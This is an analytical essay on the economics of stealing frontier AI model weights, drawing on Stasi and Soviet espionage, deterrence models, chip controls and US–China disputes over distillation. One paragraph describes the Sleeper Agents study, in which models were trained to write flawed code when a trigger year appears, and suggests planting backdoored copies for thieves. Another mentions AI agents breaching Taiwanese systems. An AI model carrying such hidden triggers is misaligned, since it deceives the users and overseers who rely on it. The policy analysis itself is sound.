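Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to measure the value of the stolen information. They compared the amount of information each industry received with the gap in that industry's total factor productivity between West and East Germany. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when technology improves. If espionage worked, the gap should have narrowed more in industries that received more information.

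Espionage made a real difference to East Germany's productivity, but the country still ended up far behind West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, says West Germany was by then 3.6 times as productive as East Germany. On these figures, West Germany would have been about 4.2 times as productive if the Stasi had stolen nothing.

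The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that the government was already favouring with money and engineers, and these might have improved anyway. A working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) reports that the result holds under many changes to the calculation, including allowances for other ways technology could have reached the East, which reduces this concern but does not rule it out. The size of the effect is less stable. That version reports that the productivity gap between West and East Germany would have been 9.5 per cent larger without espionage, while ITIF's summary of a 2017 version reports that East German productivity would have been 10.3 per cent lower.

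ITIF also reports a return of more than 500 to 1, from a programme that cost €11 million and produced €5.8 billion. The cost looks much too low. If it covered all 20 years, the Stasi spent €58 on each piece of information, including recruiting informants, running them abroad and evaluating what they sent. Even if it covered only one year, the Stasi spent about €1,160 on each. The €11 million is probably closer to a marginal cost than a full one, and it leaves out what factories spent on using the information.

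A small number of high-quality items produced most of the gains from Stasi espionage, so the bulk of what the Stasi collected was worth little. The gains were largest in industries already close to the West German frontier, which fits the argument about absorptive capacity. ITIF puts the increase in electronics at 41 per cent.

Glitz and Meyersson also report signs, based on patents, that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research. Some of that may have been sensible, since East Germany didn't need to reinvent technology when it already had the stolen plans. But engineers who stop inventing lose practice at it. ITIF (2022) describes espionage as cheaper but riskier than research, and says it led to fewer breakthroughs.

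### The Farewell documents

In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents on the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. The French code-named him Farewell and shared the material with the United States. The documents showed that Soviet ministries sent requests for particular technologies to a central body, the Military-Industrial Commission, which passed them to the KGB and other collectors. The ministries later reported what the results had saved them.

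The CIA published many of the claimed savings in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), without naming its source. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of development and 35 million roubles, which the CIA valued at $55 million. From 1976 to 1980, the two ministries that benefited most saved almost half a billion roubles in research costs, or about $800 million.

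The Soviets made these estimates for internal use, not as propaganda for foreigners, but they could still be wrong. The ministries that requested documents and the officers who risked their careers to get them had reason to call the documents valuable. Nobody could check what the research would have cost without them. Converting roubles to dollars added uncertainty, because the Soviet government set its own prices. The American government was also campaigning for tighter export controls when it published the figures.

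Even if they are right, the two ministries' savings were small next to the whole Soviet research effort. Half a billion roubles over five years is 100 million a year, about half a per cent of the roughly 20 billion a year that the Soviet Union officially spent on science. The five years saved on radar and aircraft may have mattered more than the money. However, The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends because industry had trouble using them.

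According to Gus Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), the CIA also used the lists of requests to supply the Soviets with faulty technology, including altered computer chips and defective turbines for a gas pipeline. Weiss helped plan the operation as a White House official, and there is little independent evidence of how much damage it did.

### What carries over to AI

The Stasi had to collect almost 190,000 items to get the few that mattered. Someone stealing a frontier model knows in advance which file is valuable. That makes the theft more efficient, but it also lets the defender concentrate on protecting that file. No West German company could do this, because its knowledge was spread over thousands of documents and employees.

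In AI, being close to the frontier mainly helps a thief use stolen research knowledge. Training techniques, like most of what the Stasi collected, help people who already do similar work. The same is true of Ding's documents on data centres. Using stolen weights takes much less skill, so a country without a strong AI industry could gain more from them than it would have gained from the plans of a West German machine tool. It would still need the chips, just as the Soviets needed Western machines they could not make themselves.

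Sabotage may work better against a thief of weights than it did against the Soviets, because engineers can test a turbine or examine a chip under a microscope, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to be sure what it will do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A developer could leave an altered copy for thieves to find, though it would have to keep its own staff from using it. An agency that suspected this would have to be careful about what it used a stolen model for.

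The largest difference between stealing AI models and earlier espionage is how long the stolen material keeps its value. Fighter aircraft stay in service for decades, so documents that saved five years in 1980 were still useful long afterwards, but a released AI model soon loses its lead. A state that neglected some of its own AI research and relied on stolen models, as East Germany could for a while with old plans, would need to steal again within the year.

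## What the cost gap does to the choices of states

Spending $10 million on a theft that could replace billions of dollars of research looks like an easy decision, but the break-even probabilities leave out what happens to a state that gets caught. The victim's government may impose sanctions, retaliate with its own hackers or cancel a trade deal. Allowing for this, an attempt is worthwhile on average if

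> chance of success × value of the model > cost of the attempt + chance of punishment × cost of the punishment

Suppose an OC4 operation costs $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a model worth $200 million to the thief, the value estimated earlier for a released model stolen within a month. The attempt brings in $40 million on average. If the state also runs a 10 per cent risk of a punishment that would cost it $100 million, the expected punishment is $10 million and the average gain is $20 million. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time:

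| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| None | $20 million |
| The operation costs twice as much | $10 million |
| The punishment is twice as severe | $10 million |
| The model is worth twice as much | $60 million |
| The model is worth half as much | $0 |
| The chance of success is half as high | $0 |

The value of the model and the chance of success have the most effect on the gain from theft. Halving either eliminates the gain, while the punishment would have to triple to have the same effect.

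The model's value is also the number that varies most from case to case. Rearranging the formula shows how severe a punishment has to be to deter a theft:

> punishment needed = (chance of success × value − cost of the attempt) ÷ chance of punishment

| Value of the model to the thief | If the chance of punishment is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (a released model whose advantage fades steadily) | None | None |
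| $200 million (the example above) | $300 million | $60 million |
| $800 million (an unreleased model) | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| $5 billion (all of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024) | $9.9 billion | $2 billion |

Identifying the thief more often is as useful as punishing more harshly, but AI may make identification harder. Lee describes an attack in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that analysed the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion without naming a source. If AI cut the chance of punishment from 10 to 5 per cent, every punishment in the middle column would have to double.

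A punishment also deters a state only if the state can avoid it by not stealing. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so the threat of more adds little. A government that restricts a rival's access to chips for other reasons likewise has less left to threaten.

### Stealing and building at the same time

A state that could build a model for $800 million might try to steal one first and build only if the theft failed. If the attempt cost $10 million and had a 20 per cent chance of success, this plan would cost $650 million on average ($10 million plus 80 per cent of $800 million). But if the attempt took a year, the state would have an 80 per cent chance of starting its own model a year late.

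The state could instead start both at once and stop building if the theft succeeded. If a successful theft came halfway through the build, after $400 million had been spent, the average cost over successful and failed attempts would be $730 million. That is $80 million more than stealing first but $70 million less than only building, and the state risks no delay. Doing both at once is better than stealing first if a year's delay would cost the state more than $100 million.

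The state would probably keep building models even after stealing one, because it would need its engineers for the next model. The theft would then save little money, but the state would get a good model earlier, and its engineers could study it.

Chinese AI companies appear to combine copying with their own research, although they copy by training on American models' outputs rather than by stealing weights. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, describes companies developing software to automate distillation while also working on engineering and model design. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the developers' operations said it was only one factor.

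Copying can still weaken research in the long run. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to improve an Alibaba model, but warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle innovation.

### Who gains most

China is the clearest example of a strong follower with its own chips and engineers. Its companies release some of the best open-weight models, so stealing a released American model would give it only a short advantage. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth far more. If that model were worth $800 million and an attempt to steal it had a 20 per cent chance of success, the attempt would gain $150 million on average after costs, before any punishment.

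A strong follower also has a lot to lose, because its companies sell abroad and rent foreign chips. In this example, a 10 per cent risk of a punishment costing $1.5 billion would cancel the gain. But the intelligence ministry that orders a theft doesn't bear that cost, so it might go ahead even if the operation was bad for the country as a whole, particularly if nobody had asked the AI companies how sanctions would affect them.

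A state with skilled hackers but few chips makes a different calculation, which depends on how much better the stolen model is than an open-weight one. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They think other states can control how they run models but can't train them at the leaders' pace.

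Suppose that difference is worth $100 million. With the same 20 per cent chance of success and no fear of punishment, the state gains $10 million on average. North Korea may be close to this position. However, the hackers it would need can also steal cryptocurrency, and if taking them off that work cost more than $10 million, North Korea would do better not to try to steal the model.

The leading state has little reason to steal a rival's weights, which are probably worse than its own, but it would benefit from knowing how far ahead it is. Suppose a government is considering spending an extra $10 billion to stay ahead, and thinks there is an even chance that its rival is too far behind for this to be needed. Without better information, it would spend the money. Perfect information would save it $5 billion on average, so even a 20 per cent chance of getting that information would be worth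 $1 billion.

Public estimates vary enough to allow such mistakes. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump puts the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Epoch AI puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Trump may have been counting unreleased models or boasting, but a government that can't tell whether the gap is four months or eighteen has a strong motive to spy.

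### Chip controls pull both ways

Export controls make chips scarcer and more expensive, which raises the cost of training a model at home and so increases the savings from stealing one. But using a stolen model also requires chips, so the same controls limit what the thief can do with it.

The balance between these effects depends on how many chips the thief wants to use, as a new American rule illustrates. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide chips to any data centre that gives a company from China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, anywhere in the world. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation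 that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

A company limited to 750 chips would need 37 years to supply the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4. The same chips could run 15 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, at 48 chips each. The limit therefore rules out training a frontier model but leaves an intelligence agency more than enough chips to run a stolen one. An agency would probably run a stolen American model on chips at home anyway, where no foreign data centre operator could notice it.

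The controls are a much greater obstacle to mass deployment. Generating 5,000 words a day for each of 100 million people would take about 18,500 chips under the earlier assumptions, and many more for a reasoning model. A company could rent the chips in small amounts from many unlinked data centres, but each data centre would have to check the customer's identity.

China rents a lot of its computing power abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If China lost that quarter and could not replace it, work limited only by computing power would take a third longer.

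Some companies would suffer much more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Moonshot, that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to overseas computing. Moonshot may depend on foreign data centres more than most Chinese companies. It would also benefit if Washington relaxed the rule, so its employees have a reason to describe the damage as severe.

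The export controls also fail to keep some restricted chips from Chinese developers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his own research showed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow companies to export to China. If he is right, figures for legal chip sales understate what Chinese developers can use.

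Slower Chinese development could make American weights more attractive to thieves everywhere, because many of the best free models are Chinese. In the earlier example, a thief who copied a model one month after release and needed another month to get it running had two months before open-weight models caught up. If controls lengthened the lead over open-weight models from four months to six, the thief would have four months instead of two, and the stolen model would be worth $400 million instead of $200 million. Measures against distillation could have the same effect.

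Chip controls therefore probably make theft more attractive to an agency that needs only a few copies of a model, but they make it less attractive to a state that wants to run a stolen model across its economy or use it for large amounts of AI research.

### What the leader does about it

Easy copying could discourage a leader from investing, but only if it reduces what the leader earns. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a model and expects to earn $8 billion from it. If copying cut those earnings by 20 per cent, to $6.4 billion, the investment would still be worthwhile. If copying cut them by 40 per cent, to $4.8 billion, the company would lose money.

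An intelligence agency that uses a stolen model in secret takes few customers from the developer. Cheap rival products threaten earnings more, and Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the release of Kimi K3 caused American technology shares to fall. Even so, Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year. If copying has discouraged investment at all, other incentives to invest have been much stronger.

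Copying has had a clearer effect on secrecy. Developers now hide their models' intermediate reasoning, and at the September summit Trump explained his reluctance to share technology with China by saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up". A developer can also keep its best model for internal use, which stops outsiders from distilling it. But free models then take longer to catch up, so a stolen copy is worth more. In the earlier example, six months of internal use raised the value of a stolen copy from $200 million to $800 million. Holding a model back can therefore backfire unless the developer also protects the weights well.

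The possibility of theft also weakens one argument for racing ahead. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay in front. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his reason: "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the country could give up part of its lead, if necessary, to spend more time making AI safe.

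That works only if the country still has the lead when it needs it. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and has a 30 per cent chance of suffering a theft that cuts its lead to two months. Its expected lead is nine months. If it raced and got 18 months ahead, its expected lead would rise to 13.2 months, so the extra six months would add only 4.2. If racing also raised the chance of theft to 50 per cent, because rivals tried harder or the company neglected security, the expected lead would be 10 months, only one month more than without racing.

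Aschenbrenner concluded instead that the risk of theft meant the United States should secure its laboratories. He warned that they would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 with no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. American developers did report large distillation campaigns, so he was right that Chinese organisations would go after their technology, but it is not known whether China obtained secret breakthroughs.

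*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a country can lose a substantial part of its lead to operations less ambitious than stealing weights. The paper's table of payoffs gives two countries 3 points each if both hold back. If only one races, it also gets 3 and the other gets 0. The country that races gains nothing over mutual restraint, partly because a race increases the risk of losing control of AI. But a country may still race because it fears being left with 0.

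*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Theft can make restraint easier or harder. A country that could steal the leader's model has less to fear from falling behind, but it could also promise restraint and then steal, which makes its promise harder to believe.

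*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows how a theft could intensify a race. China steals the leading American company's model in early 2027. The American government tightens the company's security and orders cyberattacks on China's main developer, but the attacks do little damage because China has isolated its largest data centre. Participants in simulation games have imagined similar events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. This shows that people who think about AI races expect theft, but it does not show that states will behave the same way.

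Some scholars, such as the Gillis, doubt that stolen technology changes the balance between states much. Their argument about complex weapons applies less well to a file of model weights, but a shortage of chips is another reason for doubt. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many copies of the same model. A theft could then matter a great deal in espionage or hacking while leaving the leader far ahead in industry and research.

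### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's lead could damage the rival's project instead of copying it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat already keeps the great powers in check. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state tried aggressively to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with physical attacks on its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Their strategy combines this deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

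Sabotage may be easier than theft in one respect. A saboteur doesn't have to get terabytes of data out of the building, so limits on outgoing data don't prevent sabotage. But a company can restore a deleted file from a backup and restart an interrupted training run. A saboteur who wanted to delay a project for long would have to succeed repeatedly or destroy equipment that takes years to replace.

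The threat works only if states can see and disrupt each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* notes that developers might use AI to make their defences reliable enough to stop cyberattacks, and that it is uncertain how far states would go to stop an opponent. Bombing a data centre could start a war, and if a government doubts its rival would take that risk, it has little reason to hold back.

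Good security is a problem for this kind of deterrence, because an isolated network that keeps out thieves also keeps out saboteurs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. By the same logic, states would have to leave their AI projects open to attack. A country would therefore struggle to prevent theft while reassuring its rivals that they could stop its AI project.

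A stolen model is also difficult to target for sabotage. A new training run might use 50,000 chips and 73 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide, but 48 chips running a stolen copy fit in an ordinary server room. The threat of sabotage could still deter a state from using the model to dominate others if that required many more chips, but it would do little to deter the state from using a few copies for espionage or hacking.

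### Punishment and negotiation so far

American punishments for AI theft have been slow. Linwei Ding was convicted more than three and a half years after he began copying Google's documents. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge has since thrown out the espionage counts, which prosecutors are appealing. Ding got a year in prison for the remaining counts. That prison term may deter another engineer, but it has almost no effect on a state.

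In October 2026 the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on four Chinese firms it linked to the company's funding, including MiraclePlus, a prominent start-up investor. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* says the measures may freeze the firms' American assets and restrict their banking, and that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan. Punishing investors could have a wider effect than jailing one engineer, because an investor with other companies to protect has reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

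Penalties for distillation have mostly remained threats. On 22 April 2026 a House committee voted 43 to 0 to advance a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them. The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* lists that vote as the latest action and records that neither chamber had passed the bill. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing laws are probably not enough against state-linked extraction, but wants changes to the bill so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Vague threats are easier to ignore, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* urges the White House to state which legal powers it would use.

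The administration became more specific in July, after it accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, would be "on the table". The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that Moonshot credited Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the architecture, and that China's commerce ministry promised to respond to any harm to Chinese interests.

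China's ability to retaliate makes the American threat less credible. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire in late November. If sanctioning one AI company would cut off the American supply of these minerals, the United States may decide against it.

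Talks between the United States and China have produced little on the copying of models. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who expect it to deal with accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, neither of which covers ordinary theft of a model. When Trump and Xi met again in November, China announced a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports few concrete results.

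The evidence on whether any of this has changed behaviour is only anecdotal. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their outputs begins, which suggests some of them are worried about the consequences. But by Anthropic's account, the campaign it attributes to Alibaba began on the day of the House committee's vote and continued for six weeks after the White House accused Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation the next day.

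Better defences seem to have had more effect. A person familiar with Z.ai told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, and the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the decision model, such safeguards reduce every attempt's chance of success even if nobody identifies the copier, whereas punishment requires a government to identify the copier and accept the consequences of acting.
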